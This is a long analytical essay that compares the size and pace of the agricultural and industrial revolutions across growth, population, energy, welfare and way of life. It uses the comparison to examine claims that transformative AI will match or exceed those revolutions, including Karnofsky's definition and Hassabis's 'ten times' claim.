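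However, Bowles's foraging average comes from only a few groups whose returns varied widely, and in one of his two statistical tests, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was between 5% and 8%. He concludes that the evidence does not support the idea that farming was generally more productive at first, and that it suggests the opposite. The first conclusion is safer because the sample is so small.

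It may still have made sense to farm a little. A forager family that spends a few hours on a garden can keep hunting deer and give up its least rewarding wild food, perhaps small seeds that take all day to collect, so the garden only has to do better than the seeds. This explains low-level food production well, but it makes full-time farming harder to explain, because a family that keeps expanding its fields eventually has to give up the deer too. Bowles cites work suggesting that rice took as long as 5,000 years to domesticate in China, which would be surprising if farming had offered an obviously better living.

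He proposes that farming spread because it gave groups an advantage over foragers. A few groups probably took it up where local conditions made it worthwhile. Settled mothers did not have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they could have more children. Farmers also had stores and livestock that others might steal, which gave them a reason to invest in weapons, and their greater numbers helped them take land from foragers. Farming could therefore expand even if farmers worked harder and ate worse than foragers did.

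Property may also have mattered, as North argued. In WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), Bowles sums up early farming as "not a bargain" and describes a later study that makes property part of the explanation.

This matters when the agricultural revolution is measured by output. Total output eventually rose because there were more people, but output per hour may well have fallen at first. Productivity statistics from the time would have shown no improvement, or a decline. AI could spread for similar reasons if companies or armies adopted it mainly to avoid losing to rivals that had, although most forecasts assume that it would also raise productivity.

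### How farming crossed Europe

Farming spread through Europe much faster than it had developed in southwest Asia. Farmers reached Greece about 8,500 years ago and Britain about 6,000 years ago, roughly 2,500 kilometers away. This works out at about one kilometer a year, the average that Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza had estimated from radiocarbon dates in the 1970s. They explained it with a "wave of advance", in which farmers multiply at the frontier and their children settle a little farther on. In its simplest form, the wave travels at a speed of:

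v = 2 × √(r × D)

Here r is the growth rate of the farming population at the frontier. D measures how far farmers move, and equals the average squared distance between a parent's home and a child's, divided by four times the length of a generation. Suppose the frontier population grows by 3% a year, people settle about 32 kilometers from their parents, and a generation lasts 30 years. D is then about 8.5 square kilometers a year, and the wave advances about one kilometer a year, so farming can cross a continent without any individual traveling far.

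The actual advance was uneven. Farmers moved from Hungary to the Paris region within a few centuries and spread quickly along the Mediterranean coast, probably by boat. They then stopped short of Scandinavia for about 1,000 years. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* applies the wave model to the move into Scandinavia about 6,000 years ago. It uses radiocarbon dates to estimate how fast the farmers' population grew, because there are no records of preindustrial farmers settling empty land that far north.

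The model works whether farmers moved or foragers copied their neighbors, and archaeologists disagreed for decades about which happened. Ancient DNA has largely settled the question for Europe. Most of the ancestry of its early farmers came from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and they mixed with local foragers to varying degrees as they spread. In Britain, the people who arrived with farming replaced most of the earlier population. Khan compares the process to the European settlement of the Americas, where newcomers almost entirely replaced the local people in some regions but mixed with them in others.

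In southwest Asia, by contrast, separate peoples seem to have taken up farming and passed crops and animals to one another. Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues reported in 2016 that early farmers in the Levant and in the Zagros Mountains of Iran were genetically distinct, and that each group descended largely from local foragers. Parts of North Africa may have followed a similar course. Mark Lipson and colleagues (2025) found that people in what are now Algeria and Tunisia kept mostly local forager ancestry long after farmers had arrived from Europe.

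Foragers in southwest Asia took up farming through small choices spread over more generations than anyone could remember. Many European foragers instead saw farmers arrive from elsewhere, clear the forest and outnumber them within a few lifetimes. Someone who says that AI will resemble the agricultural revolution could have either experience in mind, and the second is far more alarming.

### Whether it was a revolution at all

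In the widely read *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott disputes the usual story and emphasizes how little followed from farming at first. The first small states appeared in Mesopotamia around 3100 BCE, more than 4,000 years after people there had begun to settle and domesticate crops. During that time, many communities combined farming with fishing, hunting and herding, and could rely on the others when one failed. Scott argues that states grew up around cereals because a grain crop ripens all at once above ground, where a tax collector can see and measure it. Even after states formed, many people lived outside them, and some fled to avoid taxes and forced labor.

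The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow go further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argue that it makes no sense to talk of an agricultural revolution when cultivation took some 3,000 years to produce fully domesticated cereals. Experiments suggest domestication could have taken 200 years or less, so they think early cultivators avoided becoming dependent on farming, and they call some of this cultivation "play farming." They also point to Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic town in Anatolia where people grew crops for many centuries without leaving clear signs of a ruler.

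The slow pace of domestication is weaker evidence of choice than they suggest, because harvesting unripe grain or restocking from wild stands would have slowed it whatever people wanted. Their political argument is stronger. If farming communities could go for thousands of years without kings, then Gellner was wrong to treat rule by warriors and priests as almost unavoidable in farming societies. This is evidence against the view that farming alone produced the whole way of life that eventually grew up around it.

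But a change can be slow and still be the largest in history. Over the following millennia, farming turned a world of foragers into one where only about 1% of people still foraged, and neither book disputes that. The change also seems less slow when measured against the time that came before it. Three thousand years is about 1% of the time our species has existed. That is similar to the share for Britain's Industrial Revolution, whose usual length of 70 years is about 0.7% of the time since people in southwest Asia first had domesticated crops.

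Scott, Graeber and Wengrow undermine any argument that takes the size and date of the agricultural revolution from the same event. The size comes from the full replacement of foraging, which took most of 10,000 years, but the date usually refers to the first few villages that planted cereals. If AI followed the same course, people could use it for many generations, and sometimes abandon it, before most of the change arrived, but few people who make the comparison expect this.

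## How industry grew out of farming economies

Industry took generations to become established and farming took millennia, but both began more slowly than the word "revolution" suggests. In the 1960s, economic historians believed that British growth had jumped in the 1780s. Most now think that output per person grew at about the same pace between 1760 and 1830 as it had earlier in the 18th century. So there was probably no jump in British incomes during those years to compare AI with.

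### The lower estimates of British growth

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first detailed national accounts for the period in 1962. About twenty years later, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley separately reworked the figures and found slower growth. Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, calculated that industrial output had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates indicated. Crafts extended the revision to the whole economy. Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, sets the old and new annual growth rates side by side:

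| Period | Output per person (Deane and Cole) | Output per person (Crafts) | Industrial output (Deane and Cole) | Industrial output (Crafts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44% | 0.3% | 0.74% | 0.62% |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52% | 0.17% | 1.24% | 1.96% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61% | 0.52% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98% | 1.98% | 2.9% | – |

At the growth rate Crafts estimates for 1760–1800, output per person would take about 400 years to double. At his rate for 1800–1830, it would take 134 years, three times as long as at Deane and Cole's rate.

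Crafts estimated slower growth than Deane and Cole but left the estimates for the mid-19th century almost unchanged, so Britain must have been richer in 1760 than historians had thought. Wrigley (2003) calculates in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that output per person rose by 29% between 1760 and 1831 on Crafts's figures and by 87% on Deane and Cole's. If both series end at the same level, output per person in 1760 was about 45% higher than Deane and Cole estimated (1.87 / 1.29), and the growth that produced it must have come before 1760.

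### Fast industries in a slow economy

Some industries grew very fast. Cotton output rose by 7.6% a year between 1760 and 1800, up from 1.4% in the previous sixty years, and iron output rose by 4.1% a year, up from 0.6%. Linen growth barely sped up, from 1.25% to 1.44%. But farming, building, baking, tailoring and other traditional trades probably made up nearly 90% of the economy in 1760, and most of them changed slowly.

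National growth is an average of the growth in each part of the economy, weighted by size:

g = s · m + (1 − s) · t

Here g is the national growth rate, s is the modern industries' share of output, m is their growth rate, and t is the growth rate of everything else. In Mokyr's example, modern industries grow by 4% a year, everything else grows by 1%, and the modern share starts at 10%. The economy at first grows by 1.3% a year. After 30 years, the modern share is 21% and national growth is about 1.6%. The two parts become equal in size after about 75 years, when national growth reaches 2.5%, nearly double its initial rate, even though neither part has sped up.

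AI could likewise spread quickly for decades without much effect on GDP. But the example assumes that modern industries keep growing by 4% a year however large they become, and a technology that grows quickly while small may slow down as it gets larger.

Falling prices limited what Britain gained from cotton, its fastest-growing industry. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, notes that the relative price of a standard piece of calico fell by about four-fifths between the early 1780s and the late 1820s. Britain exported much of its cloth, so foreign customers shared the benefit, and each yard sold abroad paid for fewer imports. British incomes therefore rose by less than the improvement in spinning and weaving would suggest.

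### Growth before the factories

In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published annual estimates of output going back to 1270. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to them and found that output per person grew at these rates:

- Before 1663: 0.03% a year
- 1663 to 1707: 0.84% a year
- 1707 to 1822: 0.27% a year
- After 1822: 1.03% a year

By these figures, output per person grew three times as fast in the late 17th century as it did during most of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts and Mills chose the dates of the breaks largely by eye, so their narrow margins of error (0.21% to 0.33% for 1707–1822) probably understate the uncertainty.

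A break in growth is easier to see in total output. England's population hardly grew between 1650 and 1750, then grew faster than ever before, and output grew even faster. Crafts and Mills find that trend growth in total output stayed well below 1% a year from the 16th century through the 18th, then peaked at about 2.3% in 1857. A forecaster who measures growth by total output will therefore see a larger industrial revolution than one who uses only output per person.

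Early growth did not make industrialization certain. Wrigley points out that the Dutch were about a century ahead of the English. In the 1670s, only about 40% of Dutch workers farmed, a share that England reached around 1800. In 1700, 34% of Dutch people lived in towns of at least 5,000, a larger share than in England a century later. The Dutch economy then stalled, and the share living in towns fell to 29.5% by 1800. Wrigley argues that energy from coal kept England from stalling too.

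Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, look for the start of growth in productivity, which is how much people can produce with given amounts of land, labor and capital. Their simplest model links wages to the number of workers:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

When the supply of land is fixed, real wages rise with productivity and fall as the number of workers grows. Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Since the amount of land was the same, productivity can't have changed much either. During the 17th century, wages began to rise above what the earlier relationship between wages and population would predict, which means productivity was growing.

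Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity didn't grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Gregory Clark, using a different method based on the prices of land, labor and capital, estimates that productivity was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th.

Even 5% a decade is only about half a percent a year. The figure is low partly because Bouscasse and colleagues treat the shrinking importance of land as a separate change. Once coal supplied energy that used to come from fields and woods, extra workers no longer pushed wages down as much, and α fell from 0.54 to 0.29. If they hold α fixed, their estimate of productivity growth after 1800 rises to 16% a decade. The size of the break therefore depends a lot on how an economist accounts for land. Wrigley sees the escape from the limits of the land as the Industrial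 Revolution itself, so an estimate that sets it aside leaves out much of what he thinks happened.

### The case for a real break

Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, argue that national growth rates are the wrong measure of an industrial revolution. They also doubt that the rates are accurate. Crafts's sample of industries omits food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering, among others. His estimates of employment in each sector rely on burial records, which seldom give an occupation for women or children. Yet employers probably depended on women and children more during these decades than at any other time. The wheel on one early version of the spinning jenny was positioned to best suit children aged nine to twelve.

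National totals can also hide local changes. British output of woollen cloth rose by 150% over the 18th century, while Yorkshire's share of it rose from around 20% to around 60%. Yorkshire's output must therefore have grown to about seven and a half times its earlier level, while output in the rest of the country rose by only about a quarter.

Berg and Hudson doubt that the economy divides neatly into modern and traditional parts, as Mokyr's example requires. Cotton manufacturers often spun yarn by steam power in a factory and then paid families to weave it by hand at home. Peter Stubs of Warrington kept an inn, brewed beer and made files, which he strengthened with carbon from the dregs in his barrels. Mokyr accepts that the line is blurred but replies that the average would still change gradually however many parts the economy had.

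It is hard to say how much the missing data matter. Mokyr reports that Javier Cuenca's higher estimates for cotton would raise GDP growth between 1760 and 1801 from about 1% a year to 1.4%. Britain's population rose by about 40% in that time, so output per person would have grown by 25% instead of 6%. That is a big difference, but even 25% over four decades is only about half a percent a year.

Mokyr accepts that overall growth was slow but argues that there was still a revolution. Modern industries were at first too small to make national growth jump, so the lack of a jump isn't evidence against sudden change within them. The number of patents began to rise sharply in the late 1750s. He also stresses that the change lasted, whereas earlier periods of growth had ended in stagnation. Crafts and Harley don't deny that there was a revolution, and Mokyr quotes them as saying that new industrial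 technology created "a genuine Industrial Revolution" in Britain's economic and social structure. They and their critics disagree more about how well growth statistics can capture what happened than about what happened.

The date of the break from earlier growth varies by more than two centuries depending on the measure. English productivity began to rise around 1600 and patents in the late 1750s, but output per person began growing at its modern pace only in the 1820s. Muehlhauser dates the upturn in many measures of global well-being to between about 1800 and 1880.

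### From Britain to the rest of the world

Other countries industrialized partly by copying Britain and hiring British workers. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but many people evaded the rules. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and was running water-powered spinning machines in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Belgium became the first industrial country in continental Europe, and France and the German states followed, mostly from the 1830s.

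Britain kept its lead for much of the nineteenth century. Wrigley cites Angus Maddison's estimates for 1870, which put output per person at $3,191 in the United Kingdom, $2,445 in the United States and $1,876 in France, all in 1990 international dollars. By 1900, the United States and Germany had successfully challenged Britain's position. Countries that industrialized later could grow faster, probably because they could borrow methods that Britain had needed decades to develop. Crafts estimates that Continental countries raised average income from $400 to $550 (in 1970 dollars) in about a third of the time Britain took.

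However, income is an unreliable guide to which countries had industrialized. In 1820, the Netherlands had few factories, but Maddison puts its output per person at $1,821, compared with $1,707 for the United Kingdom. The UK figure includes Ireland, which was much poorer. For England and Wales alone, it would be about $2,169.

Japan's government began importing machinery and hiring foreign engineers after the Meiji Restoration of 1868. It opened a model silk mill at Tomioka in 1872, and large cotton mills followed in the 1880s. Russia built railways and heavy industry rapidly in the 1890s. South Korea and Taiwan industrialized mainly from the 1960s. China built state-owned heavy industry in the 1950s, but most of its people still farmed when market reforms began in 1978. Many countries in sub-Saharan Africa still have little manufacturing.

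Richard Arkwright set up his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, a century before the mill at Tomioka. China did not become the world's largest manufacturer until about 2010. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the whole world within a few decades is therefore predicting that it will spread much faster than industry did.

### When to stop counting

Industry spread so slowly that it is hard to say when the Industrial Revolution ended, and its measured size depends heavily on the end date chosen. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long 1998) puts world GDP per person at no more than about 200 international dollars at any date up to 1800. The table gives De Long's estimates from 1800 onward, in 1990 prices.

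| Year | GDP per person, adjusted for new goods | Multiple of 1800 | GDP per person, unadjusted | Multiple of 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 195 | 1 | 722 | 1 |
| 1850 | 300 | 1.5 | 788 | 1.1 |
| 1900 | 679 | 3.5 | 1,263 | 1.7 |
| 1950 | 1,622 | 8.3 | 2,138 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6,539 | 33.5 | 6,103 | 8.5 |

De Long's preferred series, which includes the adjustment for new goods, rises 1.5-fold from 1800 to 1850 and more than 30-fold from 1800 to 2000. Two of the five doublings since 1800 came after 1950. Ending the comparison in 1850 leaves out most of what industry eventually made possible, but ending it in 2000 credits the Industrial Revolution with antibiotics and computers.

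The adjustment for new goods matters almost as much as the end date. De Long estimates that about three-quarters of world spending is on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some economic models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods available. He therefore multiplies growth since 1800 by another factor of four, which he calls somewhat arbitrary.

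Some adjustment is reasonable, since GDP understates the value of new products. But this adjustment adds about 41% every fifty years and accounts for most of the rise before 1850. Without it, world GDP per person grew by 9% between 1800 and 1850, and the rise to 2000 was 8.5-fold.

The earlier estimates are much weaker because De Long inferred income from population growth. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), Equitable Growth's reprint of the paper with new comments, he jokes that this method lets economists make up data "out of thin air." He relied on the pattern between 1820 and the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person.

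His method makes income appear to rise as farming spreads, from $93 in 10,000 BCE to $113 in 3000 BCE, although skeletons suggest that early farmers were worse nourished than foragers. Even so, What We Owe the Future found that, of the long-run series for the world economy, only his and the Maddison Project's came close to good practice.

How much growth AI would have to produce to match the Industrial Revolution depends heavily on the end date chosen for industry. If output per person grows by 2% a year, it rises by 29% in about 13 years, which is as much as Britain's rose between 1760 and 1831. The world could therefore match that growth before 2040 without any help from AI. At the same rate, an 8.5-fold rise takes 108 years and a 33.5-fold rise takes 177. A forecaster who says that AI will raise incomes as much as the Industrial Revolution did needs to give both the end date for industry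 and how many years AI will have to match it.

### The two revolutions side by side

| | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Independent origins | At least eleven | One, in Britain |
| Time to take hold locally | About 2,500 to 4,000 years in southwest Asia | About 70 to 100 years in Britain |
| Time to spread worldwide | Most of 10,000 years | More than 200 years, and still incomplete |
| Income per person | Little change or a fall, for millennia | A slow rise at first, then 8- to 33-fold by 2000 |
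| Awareness at the time | Probably none where farming began | Some by the early 19th century |
| Turning back | Several societies did | No industrial society has for long |

People on several continents began farming independently. But after Britain industrialized, every other country could learn from it, so nobody can tell whether or when another would have industrialized on its own.

Someone born in Britain in 1760 could have lived to see railways, but the change to farming in southwest Asia took many lifetimes. Even if Britain's transition began with the rise in productivity around 1600, it took about 250 years, at most a tenth as long as the change to farming.

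Farming crossed Europe at about a kilometer a year as families settled new land. Industry could spread faster because one mechanic could carry the knowledge across an ocean, but building railways and factories and training workers still took decades in each country.

Farming populations grew until most of the gain in food per person had disappeared, whereas industrial output eventually outgrew population.

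Each generation in southwest Asia probably saw too little change to recognize an agricultural revolution, whereas the foragers whom farmers displaced in Europe probably saw enough. In Britain, the merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that the speed of progress in manufacturing "exceeds all credibility." But Mokyr notes that nobody could yet know whether the progress would last, and some economists thought it wouldn't. French-speaking writers were calling the change an industrial revolution by the 1830s, and the name became popular after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in 1884.

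Early farmers could return to wild food while their population was small enough to live on it, as the Cheyenne later did. A modern industrial country that gave up its machines could not feed its population. The Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities in 1975 to create a purely agrarian society, and well over a million people died before the regime fell in 1979. Cambodia had little industry to abandon, so even this is not a clear case of an industrial society giving up industry.

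## Whether one scale can cover both revolutions

People who name the agricultural and industrial revolutions together usually imply that both belong at the top of one ranking. A measure supports this if it places both far above every other change in history and fairly close to each other. The table applies that test to the five readings. Where the figures allow, it attributes all the change between 10,000 BCE and 1750 to farming.

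| Reading | Farming | Industry | Close to each other? | Both far above everything else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (Hanson, CES) | Output doubles 246 times as fast | Output doubles 144 times as fast | Yes | Yes, but the model has room for only two jumps |
| Population (Kremer) | 180-fold rise | 11-fold rise | No | No |
| Energy per person (Morris, Western core) | 7-fold rise | 6.6-fold rise | Yes | Only if farming gets credit up to 1750 |
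| Welfare | Shorter and probably sicker people in many regions | 36 more years of life expectancy by 2000 | No | Only industry |
| Way of life | Foragers fall from everyone to about 1% of people | Farm workers fall from 37% to about 1% of Britain's workforce | Roughly | Probably, as a matter of judgment |

The two revolutions score reasonably close together on growth, energy and way of life. Farming scores far higher than industry on population but far lower on welfare, where its score may be negative.

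Muehlhauser points out that his measures of well-being all turned upward shortly after 1800, though they could easily have moved independently. One of them can therefore fairly safely represent the Industrial Revolution. This doesn't work for the agricultural revolution, because farming multiplied the number of people while probably making many of them less healthy.

Population also fails the other half of the test. On Kremer's figures, it grew 34-fold between 5000 BCE and 1 CE, from 5 million to 170 million. That is three times the factor for the industrial era, and the period began after people in southwest Asia had taken up farming. Anyone who counts those millennia separately has to rank them above the Industrial Revolution on this measure.

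Energy works as a scale for both revolutions only because so many centuries are counted as part of the agricultural one. Morris's energy estimates rise by a factor of 1.6 between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, and by a further factor of 3.9 between 5000 BCE and 1 CE. If the agricultural revolution ended when villages came to live mainly on crops and herds, the later age of plows, metal tools and empires was the bigger event by this measure.

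Growth is the best candidate for a single scale, though it covers both revolutions partly because of how Hanson built his model. When he sums exponentials instead of using the CES formula, farming speeds up growth by a factor of 267 and industry by a factor of 57. Roodman's smooth curve has no jumps to rank.

### Ratios, gains and gains per year

Even when the measure is agreed, the ranking of the two revolutions depends on which calculation is used. The table shows three calculations based on Morris's energy figures for the Western core, in kcal per person per day.

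| Calculation | Farming, 10,000 BCE to 1800 | Industry, 1800 to 2000 | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 38,000 / 5,000 = 7.6 | 230,000 / 38,000 = 6.1 | Farming, by about a quarter |
| Gain | 38,000 − 5,000 = 33,000 kcal | 230,000 − 38,000 = 192,000 kcal | Industry, about 6 times |
| Gain per year | 33,000 / 11,800 = 2.8 kcal | 192,000 / 200 = 960 kcal | Industry, about 340 times |

Farming's lead by ratio is fragile, since the order would reverse if the true figure for 1800 were 11% lower. Morris thinks the error in his index is probably under 10%, but he firmly rules out only errors of 20% or more.

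Each calculation suits a different question. Ratios are the better guide to what energy does for people, because an extra 3,000 kcal a day would have given a forager a warmer shelter and better tools, but an American in 2000 would hardly have noticed it. Absolute gains matter more for pollution, because the effect of carbon dioxide on the atmosphere depends on how many tons are emitted. Gains per year are the most relevant to whether laws and institutions can keep up.

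Hanson compares growth rates before and after each revolution. The two accelerations look similar when he measures total output, but not when the same calculation uses Morris's figures for energy per person. In those figures, energy per person grew about three times as fast after 10,000 BCE as in the four millennia before, and after 1800 it grew about 52 times as fast as it had between those two dates.

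### Linear and logarithmic charts

On a linear chart ten centimeters tall, where equal amounts get equal height, the line for Morris's energy figures climbs 1.4 centimeters between 10,000 BCE and 1800, then more than eight in the next two centuries. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal ratios. If it is also ten centimeters tall and runs from 5,000 to 230,000 kcal, the line climbs 5.3 centimeters before 1800 and 4.7 afterward.

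Muehlhauser uses linear charts, so his lines are nearly flat before 1800. He also charts GDP per person from 1 CE to 1800 separately, and finds that it rose and fell a fair amount. Those movements disappear when the chart extends to 2000. A linear chart is a legitimate way to show how large the modern gains were, but it can't show whether proportional change was rare before 1800.

Morris warns that his linear chart is misleading because it appears to show almost no change before 1800. On a logarithmic chart, his development scores rise for most of the time since the Ice Age, with long interruptions, and the rise gradually steepens. He concludes that growth since 1800 is an extreme case of a much older pattern rather than a complete break.

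Logarithmic charts still show the modern break. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use one for GDP and war-making capacity, and the upturn is obvious. Morris's war-making score for the West rises 50-fold between 3000 BCE and 1800, then 500-fold by 2000. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's chart starts in 2000 BCE and Muehlhauser's start in 1000 BCE, so none of these charts could show the arrival of farming on any scale.

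The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale should depend on what the chart shows. A given sum helps a poor person more than a rich one, which is a good reason to chart income logarithmically. Even on a logarithmic chart, industry would still account for more than four-fifths of the rise in De Long's preferred series since 10,000 BCE. Life expectancy fits a linear chart better, since ten more years of life are worth about as much to someone who would have died at 30 as to someone who would have died at 60. The share of people living in democracies also needs a linear chart, because a logarithmic one cannot show zero.

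The choice of time axis also affects whether the revolutions are visible. In Kremer's simplest model, population is inversely proportional to the number of years left before it becomes infinite. If both population and the years left are plotted on logarithmic scales, this growth is a straight line, and neither revolution is visible.

### Morris's index as a common scale

Morris's index combines energy capture, city size, war-making and information technology. It runs from 14,000 BCE to 2000, so it covers both revolutions. In the West, the total rises from 5.45 points in 10,000 BCE to 50.63 in 1800, a factor of about 9, and then to 906.37 in 2000, a factor of about 18. In the East, it rises from 4.36 to 49.78 and then to 564.83 over the same periods, by nearly equal factors of 11.4 and 11.3.

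The match is mostly accidental. Between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, the Western score rises by 3.31 points, and energy accounts for 3.27 of them. The other 0.04 comes from city size, while war-making and information technology stay at zero. Morris's score therefore measures the beginnings of farming almost entirely by energy, though it uses all four traits for the Industrial Revolution.

The factors also depend on the year in which he weights the traits equally. He gives 250 points to the leading society on each trait in 2000. If he had instead given the West 250 points for each trait in 1800, its total would have grown about 30-fold from 10,000 BCE to 1800 and about 350-fold from 1800 to 2000, because information technology and war-making would have started the modern period with much more weight. The industrial growth factor would then be about 11 times the farming one, instead of twice as large.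 Nothing in the historical evidence favors 2000 over 1800 as the year for equal weights.

Critics raised a more basic objection long before Morris built his index. Anthropologists built similar scales between the 1950s and the 1970s, and their scores agreed 87% to 94% of the time. In 1983 the archaeologist Randall McGuire argued that "complexity" combined two things that can change independently, inequality and the variety of social roles. This agreement between the scales doesn't answer his objection, since they could all be combining the same two things. Morris accepts that much of the criticism of those older indexes was justified.

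He expects people to object that his four traits are the wrong ones, and replies that most traits have moved together through most of history, so any plausible set would give much the same result. But he uses four traits instead of energy alone because they have moved so differently since the Industrial Revolution. Both points can be right, in which case the choice of traits matters little for most of history but a great deal for the Industrial Revolution.

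Another objection is that scoring societies dehumanizes the people in them. Morris answers that explaining why the West came to dominate the world requires comparing societies, and that this takes numbers. That is a good defense of the index for his purpose, but a less convincing one for a comparison with AI, where people want to know what it would be like to live through the change.

Morris calls his method "chainsaw art" and says he would probably get different numbers if he started again. He asks only whether the errors are large enough to change the pattern of Eastern and Western leads. They may well be too small to do that, but this wouldn't show that the index can rank the two revolutions.

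### The Seshat database

The Seshat databank records historical and archaeological evidence about past societies in a common format. In 2018, Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to ask whether social complexity is one thing or several. They studied 414 societies from 30 regions and combined 51 variables into nine characteristics. These included population, territory, the size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and money.

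They used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum that best separates the societies:

S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

Each z is a society's score on one characteristic, scaled so that all nine characteristics have the same average and spread. The method sets the weights w to make S vary as much as possible across societies. If the characteristics were unrelated, S would capture about a ninth of the variation, and if they rose and fell exactly together, it would capture all of it. Turchin and colleagues found that it captured about three-quarters.

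Suppose every pair of characteristics has the same correlation r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The share captured is then (1 + 8r) / 9, so a share of three-quarters requires an r of about 0.72. That is high for evidence about societies on several continents over thousands of years.

This is a better basis for a single scale than Morris's equal weights, because the weights come from the data. But much of the research on this question uses the same data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies mathematical methods to history, counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, and six of them use Seshat.

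A single score can also hide the order in which things change. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* finds that societies first grew mainly in size, then improved their record-keeping and economic systems, and then grew again. It also notes that productive farming, cities, political hierarchy and high inequality often occur together. A high score therefore doesn't indicate that most people lived well.

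Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, grouped 271 past societies using an improved version of the Seshat data. The societies fit best into two clearly separate types, with five smaller groups inside them. They could still lie along a single dimension if they cluster toward its two ends. In that case, the important events are the moves from one type to the other, much as in the dispute over whether economic growth came in steps or along a smooth curve.

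The main problem for the comparison is the period that Seshat covers. *Rise of the war machines*, which uses the database to study military technology in pre-industrial societies, describes it as recording societies from the late Neolithic onward. The record therefore starts after people in southwest Asia had begun to farm, and the paper's analysis stops before most of the world had industrialized. Turchin and colleagues' scale mainly covers the time between the two revolutions.

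Researchers could extend the scale to cover the industrial revolution, but scores on several characteristics would have little room to rise. Britain already had courts, full-time officials, written records and paper money in 1750, so it would score about the same on those items today, even though daily life has changed greatly.

### What "or" does to the definition

Read literally, the "or" in Karnofsky's definition means that the smaller of the two revolutions sets the bar:

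bar = min(A, I)

To match either revolution, AI has to match the smaller one, and which one is smaller depends on the forecaster's measure. For both population and energy, the industrial revolution was smaller by ratio, while the agricultural revolution was smaller by absolute gain.

Some thresholds based on the agricultural revolution are so low that the world meets them without AI, through changes nobody would call transformative. Farming added 716 million people by 1750, and the world now adds that many in about ten years. Farming raised annual growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the IMF's growth forecast for 2027 is 0.3 points above its forecast for 2026.

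The problem is worse if the measure is also left open, because five readings and two revolutions give ten ways to qualify. If each had a 10% chance of coming true and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The real outcomes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still higher than the chance of any particular one.

Karnofsky probably didn't mean "or" so literally. Someone who describes a city as comparable to Tokyo or Delhi means that it is enormous, and it doesn't matter which of the two is smaller. Karnofsky's wording would be just as harmless if the two revolutions were about the same size, but whether they are depends on the measure.

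In its later clarification, Open Philanthropy describes the bar as "a transition at least as large in magnitude as the industrial revolution", dropping the agricultural revolution as an alternative. The same page repeats the forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. A forecast of 10% would be far too low if AI only had to match farming's gain in population, but bold if it had to match everything that followed industrialization.

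### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

Current claims about AI often leave out the agricultural revolution and describe AI's effects as a multiple of the industrial one. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Guardian that AI would bring change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he used the same comparison on a podcast to "quantify" artificial general intelligence.

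Hassabis explained it more fully in a conversation at Stanford (transcript published by McDowell, 2026). He spoke of ten times the impact, over a decade instead of a century, then multiplied the two tens to get a hundred and added that this was probably an underestimate.

He didn't say what the impact consists of, so someone has to choose a quantity to measure before the claim can become a forecast. Multiplying ten by ten makes sense only for change per year, since ten times as much change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change each year.

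In De Long's unadjusted estimates, world GDP per person rose by 75% between 1800 and 1900. Ten times that gain is about 750%, so income would have to reach 8.5 times its starting level in ten years, growing by about 24% a year. But "ten times" could also mean ten times as many doublings, in which case income would grow about 270-fold in the decade, or by 75% a year. With De Long's adjustment for new goods, even the first reading requires growth of about 38% a year.

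Multiplying other quantities by ten makes less sense. Ten times Muehlhauser's gain in life expectancy would be 360 extra years. The share of workers who leave farming can't be multiplied by ten, because most British workers had already left by 1900.

Hassabis probably uses the numbers to convey scale. He told the Stanford audience that a hundredfold was enough for people to try to comprehend. He also said that he is astounded by economists who ask where AI will appear in GDP, and that they should be planning for something ten times the Industrial Revolution. This doesn't answer the economists' question, though it may be sensible advice about preparation. If the impact is economic, it should eventually appear in GDP or a better measure of output. Otherwise, he needs to say what else would be ten times larger.

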